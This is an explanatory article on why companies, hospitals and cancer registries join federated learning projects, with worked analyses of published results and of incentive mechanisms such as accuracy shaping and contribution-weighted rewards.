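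Training in lockstep means that each company does the same amount of work, but it doesn't make their data equally valuable. One company's 4,000 structures might cover hundreds of proteins, while another's might cover only a few. To make the contributions more comparable, the companies agreed on a common format, a minimum quality and which structures to include. Each then checked its own data, since none could inspect another's. These rules guard against careless work, but a company could still have left out the structures from its most promising project.

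### Better predictions on private structures

Apheris tested the finished model on 1,056 structures that the five companies had kept out of training. It measured how often the model got the binding interface right, by reproducing the distances between the molecule's atoms and nearby atoms of the protein. It also measured how often the model placed the molecule correctly, with its atoms typically within two ångströms of their true positions. Two ångströms is two ten-millionths of a millimetre, slightly more than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms.

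| Model | Interface right | Molecule placed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFold3 before this training | 35.6% | 28.9% |
| Average public model | 38.4% | 32.2% |
| Federated model | 52.1% | 46.8% |

The averages for public models come from Apheris' *Superior drug discovery models, built on federated data*. The federated model led the strongest public model by 11 percentage points on interfaces and by 10 or 11 on placement. All these figures come from Apheris, which coordinated the project and supplies the software.

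These gains are much larger than MELLODDY's, though the two projects predicted different things. The federated model placed the molecule correctly in about 190 more of the test structures than OpenFold3 had, but it still got more than half of the structures wrong. AlphaFold3 places over 75% of molecules within two ångströms on PoseBusters, a public test, so the companies' structures are evidently much harder than those researchers usually test on.

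For a company deciding whether to join, comparing the federated model with OpenFold3 fine-tuned only on the company's own structures matters more than comparing it with public models. Apheris reports that the federated model also beat every model trained on just one company's data, but this result is for the combined test set.

A test that combines structures from all five companies favours the federated model. Suppose company A's own model correctly predicts 60% of A's structures and 20% of everyone else's, while the federated model correctly predicts 50% of both. If a fifth of the test structures are A's, its own model scores 28% and the federated model 50%. A's own model would still be better for A's proteins. Knowing whether each of the five companies gained requires separate results for each company's structures.

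Fine-tuning alone can also be cheap and effective. In a case study in Apheris' *Co-folding models that hold up on your targets*, OpenFold3 at first placed molecules badly in phosphodiesterase 10, a protein studied as a target for schizophrenia drugs. Fine-tuning on ten structures corrected the placement and improved results on 17 other structures. It took 20 hours on one processor and cost under $100.

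A company that already has ten structures of the protein it is studying may therefore need little help from its rivals. The federated model is likely to be more useful for proteins and types of molecule that the company has never studied, since co-folding models do best on cases similar to their training data. A company can also fine-tune the federated model on its own structures, just as the Reddit users in Yu and colleagues' study adapted a shared model.

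### Who receives the trained model

Published accounts differ on whether outsiders can use the federated model. Amsen writes that the companies would train OpenFold3 so that "the public tool improves for everyone". But *Nature* reported in 2025, as quoted in Human Progress' *Drug firms are building their own version of AlphaFold*, that there were no plans to offer the model to anyone except member companies.

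The terms that Apheris has since published support *Nature*'s account. Companies that take part in a project receive the model and own its weights by contract. In October 2026, Apheris introduced a platform for running drug discovery models, on which only members of a network can use the models trained in that network. Other customers can use public models, models from other suppliers or their own.

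The name OpenFold3 probably caused the confusion. The original model is free for anyone to use, including companies, but the version trained on the private structures is a separate model, which Apheris calls AISB-1. In *OpenFold3 Released*, Woody Sherman, who chairs the OpenFold consortium's executive committee, made a narrower promise than Amsen's in Dogum (2025). He said the model's "performance" would be public, which is not the same as releasing the weights.

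A company may belong to the network and still not receive the model. *Nature* named Sanofi and Boehringer Ingelheim among the members, but neither was one of the five companies that trained the model. Under the published terms, members choose which projects to join and receive the models from those projects. Apheris's product pages are less exact and refer only to "members of the relevant network".

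Outsiders get some benefits, though none that can substitute for the model. They can learn from the published results that private structures greatly improve co-folding models. Apheris also found a memory fault in Nvidia's open-source software for federated learning and contributed a fix.

Access to the model is therefore the reward for contributing, so companies have a much stronger incentive to join than they would if the model were public. A rival that stays out has to rely on public models and its own data.

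This reward does not depend on how much a company contributes. A company with 8,000 structures would receive the same weights as one with 4,000, unlike in the theoretical schemes that scale rewards to contributions. Equal rewards are easiest to defend when contributions are roughly equal, and the agreements Kuo and colleagues heard about followed the same logic. Such agreements also leave out small biotechs, which TuneLab serves.

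Competition is also less of an obstacle to sharing when companies have similar archives. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's model, two rivals with equal amounts of data always gain from sharing, because their costs fall by the same amount. The five companies may gain an advantage over competitors outside the project, too.

The companies in Federated OpenFold3 take a greater risk than MELLODDY's members in one respect, because each receives the whole combined model. MELLODDY's members kept their model heads private, so none gave its rivals a complete model. Apheris tests its models by trying to extract training data from them, and reports that they do not leak sensitive information. Sherman went further and told Dogum that nobody can reverse engineer such models to recover the data. The failed attacks are reassuring, but a better attack could succeed later, when five companies will still hold the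 weights.

### Two follow-up projects with less uniform data

By September 2026, AbbVie, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson had signed up for the network's next project, AISB Bind, together with AstraZeneca. The project aims to predict how tightly a molecule binds to a protein, as well as where. Three of the original five companies therefore chose to train together again. They could check the first model against their own structures, so their decision is perhaps better evidence that they gained individually than the combined test score is. The other two, Astex and Takeda, are not among the project's four founders, but they may have had other priorities or less suitable data.

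AISB Bind will use protein structures, measurements of binding strength and results from large screening programmes. Equal terms may be harder to agree on if the companies hold these in different proportions. They can't tell from the number of records or the hours of computing whether a thousand structures are worth more than a thousand screening results.

FAITE, short for "federated AI therapeutic engineering", faces a similar difficulty with biologic drugs such as antibodies. In April 2026 it was running a pilot with five companies, including Amgen. Amgen's Marti Head told Amsen that companies often use different conditions, tests and formats when they produce data on these drugs. A model that works at one company may therefore do badly at another.

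The companies in FAITE compared what they had through an independent broker, the law firm Faegre Drinker, according to the firm's *FAITE Assisted in Leveraging Federated Learning to Develop Predictive Models* (2026). The firm collected information from each company and produced anonymous analyses that helped the group design the project. Such a broker could also help companies judge whether their contributions were fair without revealing their archives to one another, if they all trusted it.

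### Producing new data instead

Companies can avoid arguments over old archives by paying for new data that everyone may use. Ligand-AI, the project that Engkvist's company has joined, is doing this. Pfizer and the Structural Genomics Consortium, a research organisation, lead the project. Developers will be able to upload their models to its database and test them there without first downloading enormous files.

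Diamond Light Source, a British particle accelerator facility, leads OpenBind and uses its X-rays to find the structures of proteins with small molecules bound to them. OpenBind's first release covered 699 compounds on a single viral protein and included binding strength measurements for 601 of them (University of Oxford, *OpenBind releases first open dataset and AI model for drug discovery*, 2026). In August, it released a fully open co-folding model and 717 new structures for testing such models (Colbert, *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*, 2026).

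The 699 compounds number only about 3% as many as the structures in Federated OpenFold3, and they all concern one protein. But one team measured them all in the same way, which avoids much of the work of reconciling archives. OpenBind hopes to recruit other facilities and eventually produce half a million structures, about 25 times as many as the five companies used.

A company with a large archive would still gain less from open data than a company with a small one. Suppose one company has 9,000 useful records, another has 1,000, and a public project gives both 10,000 more. If error is inversely proportional to the number of records, the first company's error falls by 53% and the second's by 91%.

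If open data improves public models, companies that stay out of private federations will have a better alternative, and exclusive access to a federated model will be worth less unless that model improves too. AstraZeneca is taking part in both Ligand-AI and AISB Bind.

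## Hospitals and cancer registries: gains at home and gains elsewhere

A drug company that joins a federation must weigh its own improvement against its rivals'. Cancer registries in different countries don't compete for patients, so the only question is whose predictions improve. Some medical studies also publish each site's result alongside its size, information that the drug federations have kept secret.

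### Denmark and Norway

In *Insights on Developing a Federated Machine Learning Prediction Model*, Wiqvist, Veeraragavan and colleagues predicted which patients would die within a year of surgery for colorectal cancer. They converted Danish and Norwegian registry records to a common format, then trained one logistic regression model on each country's data and a federated one on both.

They scored the models by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the measure Tan and colleagues used for intensive-care patients. The curve plots the share of deaths a model catches against the share of survivors it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging a patient loosens. The area under it is the chance that the model ranks a patient who died above one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The ranges in brackets show the statistical uncertainty.

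| Model | Danish patients | Norwegian patients |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark's own | 0.806 (0.789–0.823) | 0.791 (0.764–0.815) |
| Norway's own | 0.784 (0.766–0.801) | 0.802 (0.777–0.827) |
| Federated | 0.805 (0.789–0.822) | 0.791 (0.763–0.816) |

Neither country's own patients were ranked better by the federated model. Denmark's own model and the federated one scored almost the same on Danish patients, and Norway's own model scored 0.011 higher than the federated one on Norwegian patients. The ranges overlap so much that Norway's lead could easily be chance. Overlap doesn't prove that two models are equally good, and because all three models ranked the same patients, a direct test of the differences would be more sensitive than comparing the ranges.

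Wiqvist and colleagues conclude that federated learning improves generalizability, meaning how well a model works on patients from outside its training data. Their results support this only for Danish patients, on whom the federated model scored 0.021 higher than Norway's model. On Norwegian patients, it did no better than Denmark's model. They measure generalizability by the gap between a model's scores in the two countries, which was 0.014 for the federated model, 0.015 for Denmark's and 0.018 for Norway's. These gaps are nearly the same, and a small gap doesn't show that a model works well, since a model that did equally badly in both countries would have no gap.

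The federated model may have behaved so much like Denmark's because Denmark supplied more data. The ranges are narrower for Danish patients, which suggests there were more of them.

Norway might still want the federated model if its mix of patients were likely to change. Compared with Norway's own model, the federated model scores 0.011 lower on the usual patients and 0.021 higher on patients who resemble Danish ones. If the scores could simply be averaged, the federated model would score higher overall once the new patients made up about a third of the total. No mixture of the two groups would make the federated model better than Denmark's own.

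### EXAM: twenty institutions in the first year of COVID-19

An older and larger study found gains both at home and elsewhere. *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (Dayan, Roth and Zhong, 2021) describes EXAM, a model that 20 institutions on several continents trained in 2020 on 16,148 cases. The model uses a chest X-ray, vital signs and laboratory results from the emergency department to predict how much breathing support a patient will need 24 and 72 hours later.

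For the 24-hour prediction, the institutions' local models had an average AUC of 0.795 on their own patients and 0.667 on patients from all the sites. The federated model had an AUC of 0.920 on both, an average gain of 0.125 at home and 0.253 across all the sites.

Averaging over sites gives a clinic with two dozen cases as much weight as a hospital with three thousand. The five largest sites had 70% of the cases, while eleven sites had fewer than 500 each. The smallest had 24 cases and set aside a fifth of them, about five patients, for testing.

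A supplement to *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* lists how much the federated model outperformed six of the local models. The figures below are for predicting whether a patient would need any extra oxygen.

| Cases at the site | Federated model's lead in AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 2,994 | 0.010–0.013 |
| 1,786 | 0.028–0.036 |
| 1,065 | 0.033–0.040 |
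| 853 | 0.078–0.094 |
| 637 | 0.052–0.062 |
| 346 | 0.040–0.057 |

The lead was smallest over the site with the most data, but it didn't grow steadily as sites had less data. It is unclear from the supplement whose patients the six models were tested on, so the table may partly measure gains on other sites' patients.

Flores, Dayan and colleagues (2021) report in a preprint of the study, *Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients*, that the federated model did better than the local models on every site's own test patients, even at sites with relatively large datasets. But they trained all the local models with the same standard procedure, and they acknowledge that more thorough tuning could produce better models for a site's own patients. At the largest site, the federated model led by only 0.01, and a little tuning of the local model might have been enough to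 close that gap.

A site's mix of cases mattered as well as its size. One site had 99 cases, most of them mild, and only two severe ones among its test patients. The federated model was better at recognising those two and raised far fewer false alarms, presumably because it had been trained on severe cases from other sites.

### Twenty-one Brazilian hospitals

*Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) gives a clearer picture of what hospitals gain on their own patients, because it compares the local and federated models on the same patients at each of 21 hospitals. The models used age, sex and 20 routine measurements to predict which of 17,022 patients would die.

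The server used federated averaging for two of the three kinds of model tested, logistic regression and a small neural network. For the third, a random forest, each hospital built decision trees on its own data and supplied them in proportion to its number of patients. The server pooled the trees into a single model that combined the predictions of all 550.

The average gain in AUC was 0.002 for logistic regression, 0.060 for the neural network and 0.053 for the random forest. Most of the clear gains went to hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. The smallest hospital, which had 86 patients, gained 0.368 with the random forest and would have supplied about three of its 550 trees. However, the hospital's test set had only about 17 patients, and the 95% interval for its gain runs from 0.09 to 0.63.

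The two largest hospitals supplied the most data, but their local logistic regression and neural network models did slightly better than the federated ones, and the difference was statistically significant. The random forest was the safest choice for federation, with an average gain at 16 of the 21 hospitals.

Logistic regression probably gained so little because it has only 22 inputs, and a few hundred patients may be enough to fit their weights. A neural network needs more data, so small hospitals had more to gain from sharing one. Sharing the neural network also caused the largest loss, at a hospital in Luziânia, in the Central-West of the country, where the federated network scored 0.088 below the local one. Wichmann and colleagues attribute this to patients who differed from those elsewhere. Some of the Reddit users similarly did better alone because they wrote unlike anyone else.

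For most hospitals, the interval around the gain included zero, so Wichmann and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the federated model on its own patients before using it.

*Performance of federated learning-based models in the Dutch TAVI population* covers all 16 Dutch hospitals that replace heart valves through a blood vessel. For predicting death within 30 days, local models had an AUC of 0.65, federated averaging had 0.67, and a model trained on all 16,661 records in one place had 0.68. Pooling all the records improved on local models by only 0.03, so a better aggregation rule could not have added much.

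### Giving the largest centre more weight

In the Brazilian study, the hospitals that contributed the most gained the least. In *FedCMC*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2025) tried to reverse this pattern with a model that reads MRI scans of women with endometrial cancer, which starts in the lining of the womb. The model predicts whether the tumour has grown into the muscle beneath, which helps doctors choose a treatment. Four hospitals supplied scans, but one had so few patients that the researchers merged its data with another's, leaving three centres.

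The server weights each centre by its local model's accuracy in each round and by the number of images it has left after the method removes those it judges redundant. Centre A kept 2,179 of its 3,795 images, B kept 843 of 1,940, and C kept 613 of 691, so C's share of the images rose from 11% to 17% and B's fell from 30% to 23%. Each centre then fine-tunes the shared model on its remaining images.

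Compared with a simple average of the centres' models, these weights raised the AUC by 0.054 at centre A, 0.034 at B and 0.009 at C. Centre A, the biggest contributor, gained the most. Li and colleagues regard this as a fair reward that should encourage centres to take part.

Centre A also started with the lowest score, 0.772 compared with 0.887 for C, so it had the most room to improve. If the simple average gave all three centres equal weight, ordinary weighting by volume would also have moved the model towards A. The test sets included few women whose tumours had not reached the muscle (25 at A, eight at B and six at C), so the scores are very uncertain.

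Li and colleagues compared their method with other federated methods but not with models the centres had trained alone, so their results can't show whether centre A had a reason to join. The results concern how to divide the benefits among centres that have already joined. Contribution scores of this kind can also determine payments, which would benefit a centre even if its predictions did not improve.

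### Reasons to join without a gain at home

A hospital may want a model for patients it rarely sees. Anal cancer is so rare that the atomCAT consortium needed 14 centres to assemble 1,428 patients, or about 100 each. *An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models* reports that the resulting models also worked at two further centres with 277 patients. The models' rankings of patients by expected outcome scored 0.68 to 0.79 on a measure similar to AUC. For a centre with a hundred such patients, a model that has worked at other hospitals may be more useful than a slightly better score on its own small test set.

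The Danish and Norwegian partners had a different aim. Their work is part of FLORENCE, a project that began because patient outcomes differed within Scandinavia, according to IKNL's *European collaboration in FLORENCE project*. IKNL, which runs the Dutch cancer registry, hopes to test the findings on Dutch patients. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *FLORENCE* describes the goal as giving every treatment site an "equally good" decision-support tool. A federation could meet that goal even if it didn't improve any country's predictions for its own patients.

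Grants also make joining easier. A European regional development fund paid for FLORENCE, and a hospital that took part could get money for staff and for organizing its records. That work would remain useful even if the shared model was disappointing.

Getting the model cannot have been the institutions' only reason for joining EXAM, because Nvidia, which coordinated the study, made the model public by the end of October 2020. Even hospitals that had contributed no X-rays could download it. Flores and colleagues believe that institutions joined because they felt the urgency of the pandemic and could take part without handing over data, but this is the organisers' impression rather than a survey result. Publication was also a considerable reward for academic hospitals, since the paper appeared in *Nature Medicine* with more than 90 authors, many of them from the participating institutions.

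EXAM's sites received one another's best local models when training ended. Competing companies would be unlikely to agree to that.

Regulation can also encourage hospitals to join federated projects. The European Health Data Space, a European Union scheme for exchanging health data across borders, is testing a federated design, according to *The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning*. A hospital might join a small project now to prepare for a larger system later.

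### What hospitals report about taking part

Very few studies have asked hospitals why they joined a federation, and studies that followed hospitals that declined or left are even harder to find. Of the 21 people Kuo and colleagues interviewed, only four worked for client organisations, and only two of those four worked in healthcare. According to the interviews, projects most often failed while clients were negotiating over costs, privacy and incentives.

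*New ways to use imaging data in cardiovascular research* describes a 2021 survey that asked whether people in heart imaging used federated learning or planned to. The survey measured interest, not decisions to join. *Anonymization, accountability, and access* reports interviews with a few experts about the legal side of health data networks and does not assess what the networks cost or achieved.

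The most detailed account is *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth*, in which Peltonen and Chomutare (2026) describe, as insiders, three years of building a network of nine institutions in five Nordic and Baltic countries. Configuring firewalls took weeks, and agreeing on a common model and a code of conduct took months. They argue that most of the budget for such a project should go to coordination, governance and helping different professions understand one another. It was still unresolved who would own a model trained in several countries.

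Clinicians saw the network as a way to learn from more patients, while administrators at the same hospital saw costs and legal duties. If the administrators controlled the budget, a hospital could therefore decline to join even when its doctors expected better predictions.

Peltonen and Chomutare warn that federated learning may increase inequality, because taking part requires staff and equipment that rich institutions already have. Wichmann and colleagues describe it as a tool for health equity, because the smallest hospitals gained most in Brazil. Both could be right, since the small hospitals that may gain most from a shared model may also have the least money to join the federation that trains it.

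Peltonen and Chomutare suggest letting institutions join at different levels, with full partners supporting those that can contribute only data or a particular skill. This would help small hospitals take part but give the full partners more work. In a federation like the Brazilian one, the full partners would often be the large hospitals whose own predictions improve least.

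## Better models for bigger contributors: rewards without money

Every hospital in the Brazilian study received the same model, and the two largest gained little or nothing despite supplying the most data. A server could instead give better models to clients that contribute more. Unlike a payment, a model can be copied for free, as *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) points out. A server therefore saves nothing by giving one client a worse model, and does so only to get clients to contribute more.

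### Why nearly everyone stops collecting data

Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, work out how much data clients would collect if every record cost them something. A client that works alone with *m* records gets

a(m) − cm

where a(m) is its model's accuracy and *c* is the cost of one record, such as staff time or privacy risk. All clients have the same kind of data, so a record is equally useful whoever collects it. For their worked examples, Karimireddy and colleagues use the curve

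a(m) = A − 2√(k/m)

where *A* is the accuracy that unlimited data would give and *k* measures how hard the task is. (Where the formula is negative, accuracy is zero.) One more record raises accuracy by about √k/m^(3/2), so the client should stop when this equals *c*. That happens at

m* = k^(1/3)/c^(2/3)

Suppose *A* is 95%, *k* is 2.5 and each record costs a client the equivalent of 0.005 percentage points of accuracy. Accuracy with *m* records is then 95 − 10√(1,000/*m*) percent. A client working alone collects 1,000 records and reaches 85%. Subtracting the five-point cost of those records leaves a net 80.

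Suppose ten such clients form a federation in which everyone receives a model trained on all the records. If each still collected 1,000, the shared model would reach 91.8% and each client would net 86.8. But every client has a reason to stop collecting, because stopping alone would lower the shared accuracy by only 0.17 points and save that client five.

Clients stop cutting their contributions when the pool is down to 1,000 records. One more record is worth more than 0.005 points to a client below that size and less above it. The same reasoning applies when costs differ. The client with the lowest cost wants the largest pool, and once it has supplied that pool, the others have at least as much data as they would have collected alone. So only the lowest-cost client contributes, and it contributes no more than it would have collected without the federation. Karimireddy and colleagues call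 this catastrophic free-riding.

If one of the ten clients has very slightly lower costs than the rest, it does all the work and nets 80, the same as before, while the nine free-riders rise to 85.

### Accuracy shaping

To prevent this, Karimireddy and colleagues propose accuracy shaping, in which the accuracy a client receives depends on how much it contributes:

- For its first m* records, the client gets only the accuracy that its own data would give.
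- After that, each extra record earns it slightly more accuracy than the record costs. With *m* records it receives a(m*) + (c + ε)(m − m*), where ε is a tiny bonus.
- The increase stops when the client's accuracy reaches that of a model trained on everyone's data.

The server can produce the lower levels of accuracy by training on part of the data or by adding noise to the finished model.

In the example, a client that supplies 1,000 records receives a model with 85% accuracy, and every further 100 records add half a percentage point. If all clients are alike, they keep collecting records until the model they receive is as accurate as the full model. The table omits the tiny bonus.

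| Clients | Records from each | Accuracy each receives | Cost to each, in points | Accuracy minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 85.0% | 5.0 | 80 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 90.0% | 10.0 | 80 |
| 10 | 2,608 | 93.0% | 13.0 | 80 |
| Very many | 3,000 | 95.0% | 15.0 | 80 |

Ten clients now collect about 26,000 records between them instead of 1,000. No client collects more than 3,000, because the reward for collecting more would have to exceed 95%. All of them end up with the full model, since the threat of a worse one is enough to make them collect the data.

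Accuracy shaping can also make possible a task that nobody would attempt alone. If each record cost two points instead of 0.005, a single client would do best to collect nothing. Ten clients could collect about 40 records each and reach 79% accuracy. But it would also be stable for all ten to collect nothing, since no client would be rewarded for contributing to an empty pool. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest that the platform could prevent this by committing to supply some data itself.

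### Where the gain goes

The last column of the table is 80 in every row. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, apart from the tiny bonus, every client is exactly as well off as it would be alone. Accuracy shaping turns the whole gain from cooperating into extra data, which benefits the people who use the models.

That may suit a regulator, such as the government agency in their main example, which requires makers of self-driving cars to share data and wants the cars to be as safe as possible. It is a serious weakness for a voluntary federation, because a client that gains nothing by joining will stay out if joining has any other drawback. Karimireddy and colleagues write that they could extend the scheme to compensate clients for a fixed cost of joining.

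A client with strong data faces stricter terms than the others. Suppose one of the ten clients can collect records at an eighth of the usual cost. Alone, it would collect 4,000 records and reach 90% accuracy, or a net 87.5 after subtracting the cost of collection. In the federation, it must supply those 4,000 records before it gains anything. Each further 100 records then raise its model's accuracy by only 0.06 points, compared with half a point for the others. It contributes about 9,200 records and the others about 2,650 each, and all ten receive a model with 93.3% accuracy.

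The strong client's net is still 87.5, but it has lost its five-point lead over the others. Accuracy shaping requires rivals to contribute their own data to get the better model, but it does not prevent them from getting it.

The strong client could do better by claiming that its records cost as much as everyone else's. It would then contribute about 2,600 records and receive 93.0% accuracy, for a net benefit of 91.4. When the server can't check costs, Karimireddy and colleagues adjust the reward so that clients do best by reporting their costs truthfully. This requires letting clients keep some of the gain, so a strong client is better off if the server doesn't know its costs.

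The model also assigns a record the same cost whether a client uses it alone or shares it. A hospital with an old archive has already paid for its scans, so training on them by itself adds little expense. Contributing them carries an extra privacy risk, and the hospital could therefore lose by joining even where the formulas predict it would break even.

### Giving clients different models during training

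Wu, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2024) point out in *Incentive-Aware Federated Learning with Training-Time Model Rewards* that adding noise to the finished model comes too late in ordinary federated learning. The server sends every client the current global model in each round, so a free-rider already has a good copy when training ends. The server therefore has to treat clients differently from the start. It can do this with contribution-weighted aggregation, building a separate average for each client that includes more of the other clients' updates the more that client contributes.

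Kong, Li and Zhou (2022), in *Incentivizing Federated Learning*, propose rewarding clients according to rank. In each round, the server uses its own validation set to test every client's model and ranks the clients by accuracy. It then averages each client's model only with the models that ranked lower. Suppose the city hospital ranks first and the two district hospitals second and third. The third hospital gets its own model back, the second gets the average of two models, and the city hospital gets the average of all three. The server does not have to trust clients' reports of how much data they used.

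Kong and colleagues prove that clients would contribute at least as much data under this rule as in ordinary federated learning. They also prove that clients would contribute all their data if contributing a little more gave them access to enough of the other clients' data. The proofs assume that a model's accuracy depends only on how much data it was trained on.

This rule protects a strong client worried about rivals, because no other hospital receives the city hospital's update while it ranks first. But the best data in the federation then improve only their owner's model. The city hospital also has little reason to use all its data, since it only needs to stay ahead of the second hospital. It could train on a fraction of its scans, collect both district hospitals' updates and fine-tune the resulting model on the rest of its scans.

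The rule also weakens privacy. The second hospital receives the average of its own model and the third hospital's, so it can subtract its own contribution and recover the third hospital's model exactly.

### Rewards in proportion to contribution

Wu and colleagues replace the ranking with a sliding scale. The server sets a ceiling for contributions and gives each client access to this share of the other clients' updates:

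(contribution/ceiling)^(1 − κ)

A client whose contribution is at or above the ceiling has its update averaged with those of all the other clients. Raising κ, a number between 0 and 1, makes the rewards more equal. With 50 clients, a client that contributes a quarter of the ceiling has its update averaged with those of 13 others if κ is 0, 25 if κ is 0.5, and all 49 if κ is 1. The server picks these clients at random in each round, so even a small contributor sometimes benefits from the strongest client's data.

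The ceiling is fixed in advance because if the server compared each client with the largest contributor instead, all the clients could cut their contributions together and still receive everything. Wu and colleagues show that the total could then fall to what one client would contribute alone. They leave open how to measure a contribution, which is also a difficult problem.

Because clients receive different averages, their models drift apart. Clients with poor models then send poor updates, which harm everyone, including the largest contributor. To limit this, the server gives every client the same small chance in each round of receiving a reference model, usually one trained with the highest level of access that any client has. Wu and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, every client would reach the best model if training continued long enough. Clients that contribute more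 have a better guarantee at any earlier point.

The comparison of the rules used 50 clients and measured each client's contribution by the accuracy of its local model. Each client fine-tuned the ordinary averaged model for one pass, because otherwise every client would have had the same model. The table shows three tests in which clients had very different numbers of photographs. The last column shows how closely clients' final accuracy followed their local accuracy, where 1 would be a perfect match.

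| Photographs | Rule | Average accuracy | Best client's accuracy | Correlation with local accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Ordinary averaging, fine-tuned | 84% | 86% | −0.20 |
| House numbers | Ranking | 60% | 81% | 0.94 |
| House numbers | Sliding scale | 84% | 86% | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary averaging, fine-tuned | 53% | 55% | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ranking | 37% | 50% | 0.95 |
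| CIFAR-10 | Sliding scale | 52% | 56% | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary averaging, fine-tuned | 18% | 20% | −0.24 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ranking | 8% | 15% | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | Sliding scale | 15% | 20% | 0.83 |

Ranking matched rewards to contributions most closely, but on CIFAR-10 the average client did no better than it would have done alone, presumably because the strongest clients' updates reached almost no other clients. Kong and colleagues expected the largest contributor to get a model about as good as the ordinary one, but here even the best client's model was five points worse. Wu and colleagues had to write their own version of the ranking rule because its inventors had released no code.

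With the sliding scale, the best client did about as well as with ordinary averaging. Its reward for contributing more was that other clients did worse, most clearly on CIFAR-100, where average accuracy fell from 18% to 15%. That could matter to a company with rivals, but a hospital without rivals would gain nothing.

Wu and colleagues tested the sliding scale on 29 combinations of datasets and ways of dividing them, and measured the share of clients whose models were at least as accurate as their local ones. The sliding scale did best or tied for best in 24 combinations, and in 17 of those the share was 100%. But they scored every client on the full task, even if its own data covered only part of it. When they gave each client three of the ten MNIST digits, the average gain over local models was 63 points, largely because a model trained on only three digits can't recognise the other seven.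 A client that needed to recognise only its own three digits would have gained far less.

### How a free-rider could still get a good model

Wu and colleagues also followed a near free-rider on CIFAR-100 that had access to only 9% of the updates in each round. With no reference model, it reached 4.6% accuracy when κ was 0 and 19.2% when κ was 0.8, the more equal setting.

The reference model creates a larger loophole. Wu and colleagues recommend a 1% chance of sending it in each round. Over 1,000 rounds, a free-rider would receive it about ten times, with a 95% chance of getting at least one copy in the last 300 rounds. They observed that the free-rider's model got worse again afterwards as it took in poor updates, but a free-rider with a few test examples could recognise the good copy, save it and ignore everything sent later.

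A middling reference model would make this less rewarding. Another approach, which *CoRe-Fed* (2026) mentions in a survey of earlier methods, gives each client a submodel, a part of the full network chosen according to the client's contribution.

### Punishment in later runs

Organisations that train together regularly can also discourage free-riding by threatening to stop cooperating. Zhang, Ma and Chen (2021), in *Enabling Long-Term Cooperation in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, model a group that trains a new shared model every week or month as its data change. In a single run, clients that value accuracy highly relative to their computing costs use all their data. At most one other client uses some of its data, and the rest contribute nothing.

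Zhang and colleagues then work out a plan under which as many free-riders as possible contribute and every client is better off than in the selfish outcome. A client could still save money by breaking the plan, but if any client does, all of them go back to behaving selfishly in every later run.

Whether this threat works depends on how much clients care about the future. Let δ be the weight a client gives to its costs in the next run relative to this one. It will keep to the plan if

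δ ≥ (cost of cooperating − cost of cheating)/(cost after punishment − cost of cheating)

For example, suppose a client's cost per run is 10 when it cooperates, 8 when it cheats and 13 once cooperation has broken down. It will cooperate if δ is at least 2/5, meaning that it gives the next run at least 40% of the weight it gives this one.

In a simulation with 200 clients and δ at 0.8, the plan cut the number of free-riders from 137 to one. In another with 181 clients, it raised the number of training records by 82.3%, from 610,000 to about 1.11 million. Each former free-rider used only about 4,200 of its 10,000 records.

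The effect on the model was much smaller. Zhang and colleagues estimate the shared model's error as

1/√(records × rounds) + 1/rounds

With 50 rounds, the second term is 0.02 however much data the clients use. The extra half a million records lowered the total from 0.02018 to 0.02013, an improvement of about 0.2%. A strong client that was already contributing all its data would gain very little from the free-riders joining in.

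The threat also requires a reliable way to detect cheating. Zhang and colleagues assume that the server can verify how much data each client used, and suggest secure hardware for this. They also assume that the runs never end. They cite MELLODDY as an example of repeated cooperation, but it had three yearly runs and a planned end. When everyone knows which run is the last, no later punishment can deter cheating in that run. Clients then expect cheating in the last run whatever they do, so they have no reason to cooperate in the run before it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier run.

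### Adjusting contributions until nobody wants to change

The algorithm in *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation*, from 2026, uses neither punishments nor different models. Clients change how much data they use while training is under way. In each round, the server tells every client how much the others are using, and the client works out what one more record would be worth to it and what it would cost. It then sets

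new amount = old amount + step size × (value of one more record − its cost)

and keeps the result between its own minimum and maximum. The server recalculates each client's weight from the new amounts and averages the models as usual.

If there is only one set of amounts at which no client wants to change, and the step size is suitable, the clients' distance from it shrinks by at least a fixed percentage each round. At 10% per round, nine-tenths of the distance would be gone after 22 rounds. If there are several such sets, the algorithm adds a term that steers clients towards the one that scores best on a chosen measure of overall welfare. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the amounts settled and the shared model had competitive accuracy.

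But stable contributions can still be small. In the ten-client example from Karimireddy and colleagues' model, any contributions totalling 1,000 records are stable. If every client started with 1,000, one more record would be worth only about a thirtieth of its cost, so they would all cut back until the pool held 1,000. A welfare measure that penalised unequal contributions would then lead each client to supply 100.

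This is fairer than leaving one client to supply everything. The clients would also prefer it, because each would net 84.5 instead of the 80 it gets with accuracy shaping. But the people who depend on the clients' predictions would prefer accuracy shaping, because it makes the shared model 93% accurate instead of 85%.

### A client with little left to gain

None of these methods can give a client a better model than the pooled data allow. Suppose a client in the same example has 100,000 records, so its local model is 94.0% accurate. If nine partners contribute 1,000 records each, the best possible model reaches 94.04%. The strong client can therefore gain at most 0.04 percentage points, while each partner could gain nine percentage points.

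*Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) adds that a client guaranteed the maximum reward will get it regardless of how much it contributes. A strong client that is sure to receive the best model therefore has no reason to contribute its last records, which may be its most valuable.

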